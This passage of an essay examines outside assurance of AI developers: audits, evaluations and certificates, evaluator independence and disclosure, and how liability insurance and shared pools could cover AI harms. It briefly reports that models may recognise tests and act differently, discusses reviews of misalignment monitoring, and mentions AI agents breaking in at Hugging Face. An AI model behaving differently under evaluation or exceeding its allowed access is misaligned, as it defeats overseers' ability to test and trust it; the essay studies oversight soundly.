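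Harder tests of finished models would not solve this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that some of the worst failures may happen inside a company long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the company's controls as on the model. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo wants assessors to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work itself, but no test of a finished model can show whether the company monitored that model during training.

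The opinion can take several forms. A financial auditor may approve a company's accounts, approve them with reservations, reject them or decline to give an opinion. In May 2026, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, but rejected the argument for it, which relied partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR thought that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it agreed because of other evidence, such as its own tests. A simple pass would have left out both METR's objections and its reasons for agreeing.

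METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, so readers could see what the company had first put forward. Follow-up like this is especially important for AI because the next model may arrive within months, and an opinion about the old one may not apply to it.

### Audits, evaluations and certificates

People use several words for this kind of work, and companies benefit when customers confuse them.

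An *audit* measures a company or system against set criteria. New York City, for example, forbids employers to use automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply even if the summary shows large disparities. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), looked at 391 employers and found published audits from 18.

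An *evaluation* measures what a system can do or tends to do. METR's tests of Mythos 5 are an example.

In *certification*, a certifier attests that a product or organisation meets a published standard. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assesses risks and assigns responsibilities. A certificate for this standard normally lasts three years, with a check each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one. Such a certificate is evidence that a company has procedures and follows them, but the certifier doesn't test whether any particular model is safe.

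*Conformity assessment* is a check that a product meets its legal requirements before it goes on sale. Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems will do this check themselves once the delayed rules apply. A bank that turned its payment agent into a credit scorer would assess its own system, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. This self-assessment doesn't count as assurance because no outsider is involved. The Act requires an outside body for some biometric systems, and for AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside assessment.

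### What a certificate is worth

Suppose 60 of every 100 AI systems on the market are safe. A strict auditor passes 90% of the safe systems and 30% of the unsafe ones, so it certifies 54 safe systems and 12 unsafe ones. A customer who sees a certificate can then be about 82% confident that the system is safe, up from 60%.

A more lenient auditor, keen to keep its clients, passes 80% of the unsafe systems. Then 32 unsafe systems have certificates as well as the 54 safe ones, and the customer's confidence should rise only to about 63%. If she doesn't know the auditor is lenient, she will probably trust the certificate far more than she should.

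| What a company has to show | Safe systems that manage it | Unsafe systems that manage it | Chance that a certified system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass from one strict auditor | 90% | 30% | 82% |
| A pass from one compliant auditor | 90% | 80% | 63% |
| A pass from any one of three strict auditors | 99.9% | 66% | 70% |
| Passes from two strict auditors | 81% | 9% | 93% |

In the third row, every auditor is strict, but a company can try up to three of them and show customers only the pass. That is nearly as bad as having a compliant auditor. So customers need to know how many auditors the company asked, as well as whether those auditors are honest.

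The last two rows assume the auditors make mistakes independently. If they all run the same tests or depend on the same documents from the company, a second pass adds little.

Publishing failures would also discourage developers of unsafe systems from applying. Suppose a pass earns a company $5 million in extra profit and a public failure costs it $10 million. A developer that knows its system is safe expects to gain $3.5 million by going to the strict auditor, while one that knows its system is unsafe expects to lose $5.5 million and stays away. Applying then becomes a costly signal that the system is safe. But if failures stay secret, the unsafe developer loses nothing by trying and expects to gain $1.5 million. Even when failures are public, it will apply if it can find a compliant auditor, because it then expects to gain $2 million.

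### Who pays and who chooses

Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when the client both chooses and pays the auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Andersen risked losing both fees if it refused to sign off on Enron's accounts. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts.

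The best evidence on outside assurance comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change had the largest effect.

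AI companies still choose their own assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the evaluator METR fails any serious test of independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. It accepts no cash from the companies but uses their models for free, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

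Some of this is less damning than it sounds. Gyges compares METR unfavourably with accountants, but accountants take cash from the companies they audit, and METR refuses to. The link through RAND is indirect, and Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR. The objection to METR's free use of models is stronger, mainly because METR can't do its work without access to them, so a company could hurt METR by withdrawing access even if it had never given METR any cash.

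Gyges's strongest argument is about power. A company with listed shares in the United States must have an auditor and publicly announce any change of auditor. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. METR has no comparable authority, and Gyges expects METR's staff to know that Anthropic can remove them. Anthropic could easily reduce this worry by agreeing to announce any such removal and to let METR publish its own account of the reasons.

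Another problem is that outside evaluators can be much smaller than AI developers. METR has told reporters that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands of employees.

### Competence and liability for a wrong opinion

An independent assessor can miss serious problems if it relies on documents it is given without checking them. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion turned out not to exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly whether the money was there. An AI assessor who reads a company's summary of its safety tests, without running any or seeing the raw results, is in much the same position.

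Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* proposes making AI assurance a profession. The nonprofit, which several large technology companies founded, wants professional bodies to test assessors' skills regularly, keep public registers, investigate complaints and publish the results of disciplinary cases. It also wants member assessors to let these bodies see information about their clients, since nobody can judge an assessor's opinion without seeing what the assessor saw. These proposals are sensible, but accountants already had most of these measures in place when Wirecard failed. The proposals also address competence and misconduct more than who hires the assessor.

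Partnership on AI proposes that assessors carry professional indemnity insurance once it is widely enough available. This insurance matters only if somebody can sue them. Courts have often protected auditors from claims by third parties who relied on their work, for fear that one mistake could make an auditor liable to an unlimited number of people. Product certifiers have had similar but incomplete protection. TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, without discovering that PIP was filling them with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the devices, although it must act on signs of trouble. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021.

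For AI, full liability could drive away the assessors people most need. A nonprofit with 35 staff could never pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of damages would do little to make it more careful and might lead it to stop giving opinions. It seems better to hold assessors liable for reckless or dishonest opinions and set a modest cap on damages for careless ones. Large accounting and consulting firms, which can afford to pay more, are also entering the field.

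### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but they attributed the low risk mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

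This kind of agreement is less comforting than it seems. If a model is called safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reason weakens as models become more capable. Good safeguards could still justify confidence in the next model if they kept up with its capabilities.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. In the certificate calculation, this means they doubted that an unsafe model would fail. A low-risk finding from such methods should therefore change people's minds only a little.

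The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers could correct the public's impression without publishing the examples, which shows why outside assurance is useful.

Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light, since they worked only from the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That Anthropic let severe criticism through is mildly good evidence about the company, though it would be stronger if outsiders could be sure of hearing about a veto.

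New terms had already replaced these for later work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

The first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,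 on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

So METR published its lightest review in full and had to redact parts of the one for which it had the deepest access. This may be hard to avoid, because the most informative evidence about a company is often what its competitors would most like to have. METR reduced the problem by negotiating the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included a similar statement, reporting no important redactions apart from those it marked.

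Because most of the evidence is hidden, the public has to trust METR's judgement, which makes the doubts about its independence matter more. Cotra also objects that, even if METR is perfectly honest, other researchers can't develop common standards from opinions whose basis they can't examine. A second assessor with the same access but different funders would be a partial remedy, because agreement between the two would be stronger evidence than either opinion alone.

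### Employees who talk to assessors

An assessor also depends on people inside the company who know where the problems are. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", but it did not describe them. It called the violations a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies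 on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

A company that invites an assessor in may still limit what employees can send the assessor, because it needs to protect secrets such as customers' data. But a company could also use a vague confidentiality policy to discourage candour. Its public statement would read much the same in either case, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

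The researchers fear that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals have discouraged others from speaking openly. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, an employee who doesn't know them may decide it is safest to give an assessor short answers. The assessor then finds fewer problems and may not know why.

OpenAI could have reduced this risk with written rules on what staff may tell an assessor, and by letting METR question it about the dismissals. Legislators could do more. American law already bars the directors and officers of listed companies from coercing or misleading their financial auditors. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people in the company with the power to act. It does not protect reports to a private evaluator.

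### Licensed verifiers and legal protection

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in how AI is regulated.

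Others would make certification voluntary and offer legal protection in return. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers that meet a licensed body's standards from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. A California bill from the same year, SB 813, would have helped certified developers defend themselves against claims for injury and property damage, but it stalled in committee. Supporters argue that licensed specialists can keep up with AI better than legislators or juries, and that companies would accept close inspection in exchange for knowing what the law requires.

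The obvious objection is that companies would shop for the most lenient verifier, and legal protection makes this more tempting. Suppose a certificate blocks every claim, and a careful developer expects $1 million in claims while a careless one expects $10 million. Applying to a strict verifier that passes 90% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones saves the careful developer $0.9 million on average and the careless one $3 million. Applying to a lenient verifier that passes 80% of careless developers saves the careless one $8 million on average. The companies that certification most needs to keep out can therefore afford to pay the most for a certificate, and a lenient verifier can charge accordingly.

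Ball proposes that the government revoke the licence of a negligent verifier, and that all of its clients then lose their protection. A careful developer would have good reason to avoid a verifier with a reputation for leniency. But a verifier that certified most of the large AI companies would know that the government might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to measure regulators' results and withdraw the licences of those that fall short. This could work for common harms such as wrongly rejected loans, where a poor regulator's clients would soon stand out. It would work badly for catastrophes, which are so rare that a regulator could be bad at preventing them and still go years without one.

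The Gujarat experiment suggests a more direct reply, which is to stop companies from choosing their own verifiers. The government could assign verifiers at random, pay them from a common fund and repeat some of their tests. This would remove the incentive for verifiers to please clients by being quick and cheap, which is part of what Hadfield and Clark hope to gain from competition. The government could restore some of that incentive by giving more work to verifiers whose findings held up when others repeated the tests.

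None of these replies helps someone injured by a certified system. If the certificate blocks her claim, she bears the loss even when the verifier made a mistake. A legislature could limit the protection to punitive damages, or presume that a certified developer took reasonable care but let her prove otherwise. It could also make the verifier pay the claims that its certificate blocks. Careless developers would then cost the verifier money, so it would have the same reason as an insurer to inspect them properly.

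## How insurance prices AI risk and covers firms that cannot pay

A liability insurer can pay victims when the company at fault can't, and it has a financial reason to inspect its customers properly. But this only works if companies buy enough cover and insurers charge careless companies more.

### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed companies that could cause more harm than they could pay for. Suppose a developer has $20 million in assets and its product could cause $100 million of harm. A court can order it to pay the full amount but can't collect more than $20 million. If the developer cares only about profit, it will treat the harm as if it were only $20 million.

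Suppose the developer could spend $3 million on safeguards that cut the chance of this harm from 10% to 1%. The safeguards would prevent $9 million of expected harm, so they are well worth buying. But they would reduce the developer's own expected payout by only $1.8 million, from $2 million to $0.2 million, so it doesn't buy them.

A negligence rule can work better than strict liability here, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $1.5 million and halves the risk from 10% to 5%. Under strict liability, it cuts the developer's expected payouts from $2 million to $1 million, which saves less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, it saves the full $2 million, provided a court would notice if the developer had skipped it. So the strict liability that Weil and Porcaro want for advanced AI may do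 little to restrain a developer with few assets, unless that developer is also insured.

Such a developer has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. With a 10% risk, $100 million of cover would cost it at least $10 million a year, but without insurance it would expect to lose only $2 million. The other $8 million would cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear. Even a careful developer with a 1% risk would pay $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $0.2 million.

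### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbot app, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Families had sued it for negligence and wrongful death after their children died by suicide or suffered psychological harm. In January, the company and Google had agreed in principle to settle several of these suits, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability (Fortune, 2026). Other lawsuits and regulators' investigations were still pending.

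Character.AI's chief executive blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The operational problems seem to have been worse. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites his court declaration, which put peak revenue at $5.3 million a month and the cost of computing alone at $10 million a month in 2025. By August 2026 the company was losing $8–9 million a month. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs.

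Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a company can run out of money for reasons other than lawsuits while people still have claims against it. Investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion in 2023. The next year, Google made a $2.7 billion deal with it and hired back its founders and dozens of other employees (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Press reports at the time said much of the money would go to buying out investors. Megan Garcia sued the company a few weeks after the founders left.

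Two buyers won the auction of Character.ai's assets at the start of December. Disney bid $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A firm called Smirks and Pangs bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the models, according to Character.ai's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million is cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). Together, the bids would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's debts of more than $50 million (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*).

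The company is selling these assets "free and clear" of claims, so the buyers shouldn't inherit lawsuits over what its chatbots did before the sale. Disney asked the company to file for bankruptcy for that reason, according to a WIRED report summarised in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026). This isn't necessarily bad for claimants, because buyers will pay more for assets that come without lawsuits, and the money goes to the old company's creditors.

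Injured families rank low among those creditors. Lenders with collateral come first, followed by the lawyers and bankers who handle the bankruptcy, and then certain wages and taxes. People with injury claims normally share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. If $30 million remained for $50 million of ordinary debts and $100 million of injury claims, every creditor in both groups would get 20 cents for each dollar owed. Families who settled in January may already have their money or may be creditors too, but Google can afford whatever it agreed to pay.

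A bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits against the company. *Liability, Insurance, and the Automatic Stay* (Drazen, 2026) explains that an injured person's claim then depends on a different court with different priorities. Judges often let her continue her lawsuit if she seeks only the proceeds of the company's liability insurance, since other creditors usually have no claim to that money. A good policy can therefore be worth more to her than everything else the company owns.

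The court's main decisions so far concern the sale. On 4 November it approved the auction rules and accepted Disney as an opening bidder (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). Later that month the judge let Smirks and Pangs open the bidding for the app on condition that the company name the bidder's backer, which turned out to be the investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. Forty-two state attorneys general have objected, mainly because the company holds chat histories from about 21 million American accounts, more than 2 million of them belonging to minors. The company says no under-18 accounts will go to the buyer.

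### From application to claim

If the bank in the invoice-fraud example had required its fine-tuner to carry insurance, the insurer could have paid the insolvent fine-tuner's share of the loss instead of leaving it to others.

To get a policy, the fine-tuner would first have to tell the insurer which model it used, what the agent could do without asking, how much money the agent could move and what had gone wrong before. A company can lose its cover if it answers falsely. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation.

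The insurer might then inspect the system or hire someone to test it. It has more leverage than an evaluator such as METR, because it can refuse to sell the policy without enough access. But inspections are expensive, so a small company may get only a questionnaire.

If the insurer thinks there is a 4% chance of a $1 million claim each year, its expected annual payout is $40,000. It adds something for expenses, profit and the possibility that its estimate is wrong, and might charge $60,000. It can set conditions, such as requiring approval before the agent pays a new account, or requiring the fine-tuner to keep logs and report incidents quickly. A deductible makes the fine-tuner pay the first part of any loss, perhaps $50,000, so that it still has a financial reason to prevent losses. Exclusions list the losses that the insurer won't cover.

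When a claim arrives, the insurer checks whether the policy covers it, and usually pays for lawyers and negotiates a settlement. Two common terms in professional liability policies can leave victims with less than they expect. One counts legal costs towards the policy's limit, so $300,000 of lawyers' fees would leave $700,000 of a $1 million policy. The other restricts cover to claims made while the policy is in force. If a bankrupt company stops paying its premiums and doesn't buy an extension, people who discover their injuries later may have no insurance to claim against.

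### Why the premium should depend on the risk

A developer with a 1% chance of causing a $100 million loss should pay a premium of $1 million, ignoring the insurer's expenses, and one with a 10% chance should pay $10 million. If there were equal numbers of each, an insurer that couldn't tell them apart would have to charge every developer $5.5 million. Each careful developer would pay $4.5 million too much, subsidising a careless one.

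A flat premium also removes the financial reason to become careful. The table shows what a careless developer would save by buying the $3 million safeguards that reduce its risk from 10% to 1%. The last two rows assume the insurer relies on an inspection. Like the strict auditor described earlier, the strict inspector passes 90% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones. The lenient inspector passes 80% of careless developers.

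| Arrangement | Careful developer's expected cost | Careless developer's expected cost | Saving from becoming careful | Buys the $3m safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, $20m in assets | $0.2m | $2m | $1.8m | No |
| Full cover at a flat premium | $5.5m | $5.5m | $0 | No |
| Full cover, insurer knows the risk | $1m | $10m | $9m | Yes |
| Full cover, strict inspection | $3.8m | $7.2m | $3.4m | Yes |
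| Full cover, lenient inspection | $5.4m | $5.6m | $0.2m | No |

With the strict inspection, developers that pass pay $3.25 million and those that fail pay about $8.9 million. These premiums only roughly match each developer's risk, because a few developers without the safeguards pass and a few with them fail. The pricing is just accurate enough to make the safeguards worth buying.

Full insurance at a flat premium gives the developer even less reason to take care than having no insurance, because it no longer stands to lose its own $20 million. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for your mistakes. Victims would still be better off in one respect, because $100 million would be available to compensate them.

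If insurance is voluntary, a flat premium may not last. Careful developers would drop out first, because they get the worst deal, and the insurer would have to charge the rest $10 million. Being insured would then be weak evidence that a developer is careless.

Customers could learn a good deal about how safe an AI company is from a risk-based premium, because an insurer that undercharges a dangerous company expects to lose money. But companies rarely publish their premiums. A business customer can usually ask a supplier for a certificate of insurance, which shows the amount of cover but not the premium. A developer that wanted to show it was safe could publish its premium, its amount of cover and the policy's exclusions.

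### What policies covered in 2026

Most businesses have general liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage. Many also buy professional liability insurance for financial losses caused by bad work. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that insurers are increasingly adding AI exclusions to both kinds of policy.

Many of the exclusions use wording from ISO, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three ISO clauses, all limited to generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and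 completed work. If the pharmacy whose chatbot gave bad advice about ibuprofen had the broadest clause, its insurer could refuse to pay for the customer's internal bleeding. A large chain could pay her anyway, but a small shop might not be able to.

According to the opinion piece *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026), more than 60 American insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all have started using them. These filings are better evidence than warnings from firms that sell AI insurance, because insurers submit them to state regulators in order to use the wording, but they show only that insurers want the option. Alana McMullin, a lawyer Jergler interviewed, expects many insurers to use it soon.

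Most insurers' policies don't mention AI, according to a think-tank report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). American courts tend to read unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it, so this silence can help a policyholder who is willing to sue, though the case can take years. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. The insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, and Merck didn't settle with the last of them until 2024.

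John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so they have an interest in opposing exclusions, but he is probably right. Suppose a warehouse manager uses a safety notice drafted by a chatbot without checking it, and a visitor gets hurt. A policy would normally cover the manager's carelessness, but an insurer with a broad AI exclusion could blame the chatbot and refuse to pay.

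Some insurers sell specialist AI cover. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling chatbot cover through Lloyd's of London, and its chief executive gave the *Financial Times* the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy protects a business if its system gets worse, but may not help a person hurt by one of the 5% of answers that were wrong from the start.

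Insurers will not sell the largest developers enough cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

### Whether insurers make companies safer

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers often act as private regulators. Insurers gather information about risks, charge more for dangerous behaviour and refuse to cover the worst of it. They may do this better than governments because their own money is at stake, but the evidence is mixed.

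The most encouraging study concerns petrol stations, whose underground tanks can leak fuel into drinking water. Many American states ran funds that paid for the clean-up without charging more for riskier tanks. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in 1995, which pushed station owners into private insurance with premiums based on the tanks' age and design. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White compared Michigan with neighbouring states in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) and found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, mainly because owners closed or replaced their worst tanks early. The switch illustrates the difference between the second and third rows of the table.

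The evidence from car insurance is less encouraging. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states that made car insurance compulsory. They concluded that road deaths rose when more drivers had insurance, probably because insured drivers took less care. Insurers charge drivers more after a crash, but they can't see careless behaviour such as looking at a phone while driving.

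Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found in *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) that insurers of company directors hardly ever monitor how their customers run their businesses, although they could. The directors choose the policy and the company pays for it, so a strict insurer would lose business to a more lenient one. AI companies could also choose lenient insurers.

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance, since both deal with software that changes quickly and attackers who adapt. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that cyber insurers had done little to improve their customers' security. They had been competing for customers in a growing market and asking few questions. When ransomware claims made many policies unprofitable, insurers raised prices and began refusing companies without basic protections such as multi-factor authentication.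 Researchers still don't have good evidence of how many attacks this prevented, partly because companies with better security are more likely to get insurance.

Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods describe another obstacle in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). After a breach, lawyers often take charge of the investigation and discourage written reports, because people harmed by the breach might use them in court. The insurer then pays for the breach without learning what caused it. An AI developer facing lawsuits would have the same reason to keep the findings of its investigation from its insurer.

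These cases suggest that insurers improve safety when they can observe what makes an accident likely and can act on it without easily losing customers. They could check the age of a fuel tank, for example. They can also check whether an AI agent asks for approval before paying a new account, so insurance may work quite well for that kind of risk, but they can't yet tell whether a powerful model would behave differently outside its tests.

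### Few past claims and many future ones at once

Insurers normally learn about risk from past claims, but Doyle reported "very limited claim activity to date" for AI. An insurer would learn little even from covering one developer for years. Suppose it thinks a new customer is equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% chance of a major loss each year. After five years without a loss, it should be only about 62% confident that the annual risk is 1%, because a customer with a 10% risk has a 59% chance of going that long without one. The developer will have replaced its models several times by then, so the evidence may no longer apply.

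Insurers can pool evidence from many companies, as they do for cars. But if the companies all use the same AI model, they may have losses at the same time.

Suppose an insurer has $500 million to pay claims and 100 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $100 million loss in a given year. It should expect $100 million in claims a year. If the losses are independent, the chance that more than five customers have one, which would leave the insurer unable to pay in full, is about 1 in 2,000. If all 100 customers depend on one model and their losses come from the same flaw, the insurer has a 99% chance of no claims each year and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. The expected claims are the same, but if the flaw causes losses, the insurer is itself judgment-proof and can pay victims only 5 cents on the dollar.

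An executive at the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of losses at once. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines, banks and hospitals lost money on the same morning.

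Insurers can limit this risk by counting how many of their customers depend on each model and capping that number. They can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, though a reinsurer that covers several insurers may be exposed to the same model through all of them.

### Compulsory cover and shared pools

Since judgment-proof companies won't buy full insurance voluntarily, the obvious remedy is to require it. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory liability insurance for businesses that operate high-risk AI, but the Commission left it out of its later proposals. Weil wants compulsory insurance for advanced AI in the United States.

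In 2005, Shavell reached a more qualified conclusion. Compulsory insurance makes companies more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are. Otherwise it can make them less careful, as in the second row of the table. In that case, a government might do better to require a minimum level of assets, which keeps the company's own money at risk. But the requirement would also keep out small companies, including careful ones.

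A compulsory scheme also gives insurers a veto. If none of them will cover a certain kind of AI agent, a law requiring insurance effectively bans it, even though no legislator voted for a ban. That may be right for an agent that could shut down a power grid, but it would be wrong for a useful medical tool that insurers avoid only because they have no data on it. A government could begin by requiring insurance from businesses whose risks insurers already understand, such as those whose agents make payments, and handle catastrophes separately.

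Industry pools can offer more cover than any single insurer is willing to sell, because each member takes a small share of every policy. Pools help less with correlated losses, which hit every member at once, so governments sometimes help cover those losses. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and has the government share very large losses.

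### The nuclear precedent

The most developed scheme of this kind is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because companies wouldn't build nuclear power stations without protection from ruinous claims. Private insurers had no history of reactor accidents to work from and offered only $60 million of cover. The government promised another $500 million and capped total liability at $560 million.

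Congress later replaced the government's share with money from the industry. Each operator must now buy $500 million of cover from an insurance pool. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's roughly 95 reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for victims.

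The scheme makes claims much simpler. The insurance covers anyone who is liable for the accident, including the maker of a faulty valve, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was to blame. After a serious release of radiation, operators also give up most of their legal defences. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, the insurers began paying evacuated families' living expenses within days. They eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs.

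The second layer also gives each operator a reason to worry about the other operators' safety. Shortly after Three Mile Island, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, probably more from fear of stricter regulation than because of the contributions. The institute inspects reactors and shares the results with the industry's mutual insurer.

But the contributions do little to punish the operator that causes an accident. That operator pays the same amount per reactor as every other operator, so it bears about 1% of the second layer for each reactor it owns. Losing the reactor deters it far more. Victims may also have to wait, because an operator has to contribute at most about $25 million per reactor in any one year. And $16 billion might be much too little. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation alone for the Fukushima disaster would cost ¥7.9 trillion,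 about $70 billion at the time.

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar arrangement for the most advanced AI. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes up to a limit and would have to insure against them. Trout expects the insurers to monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation, as he thinks nuclear insurers have done.

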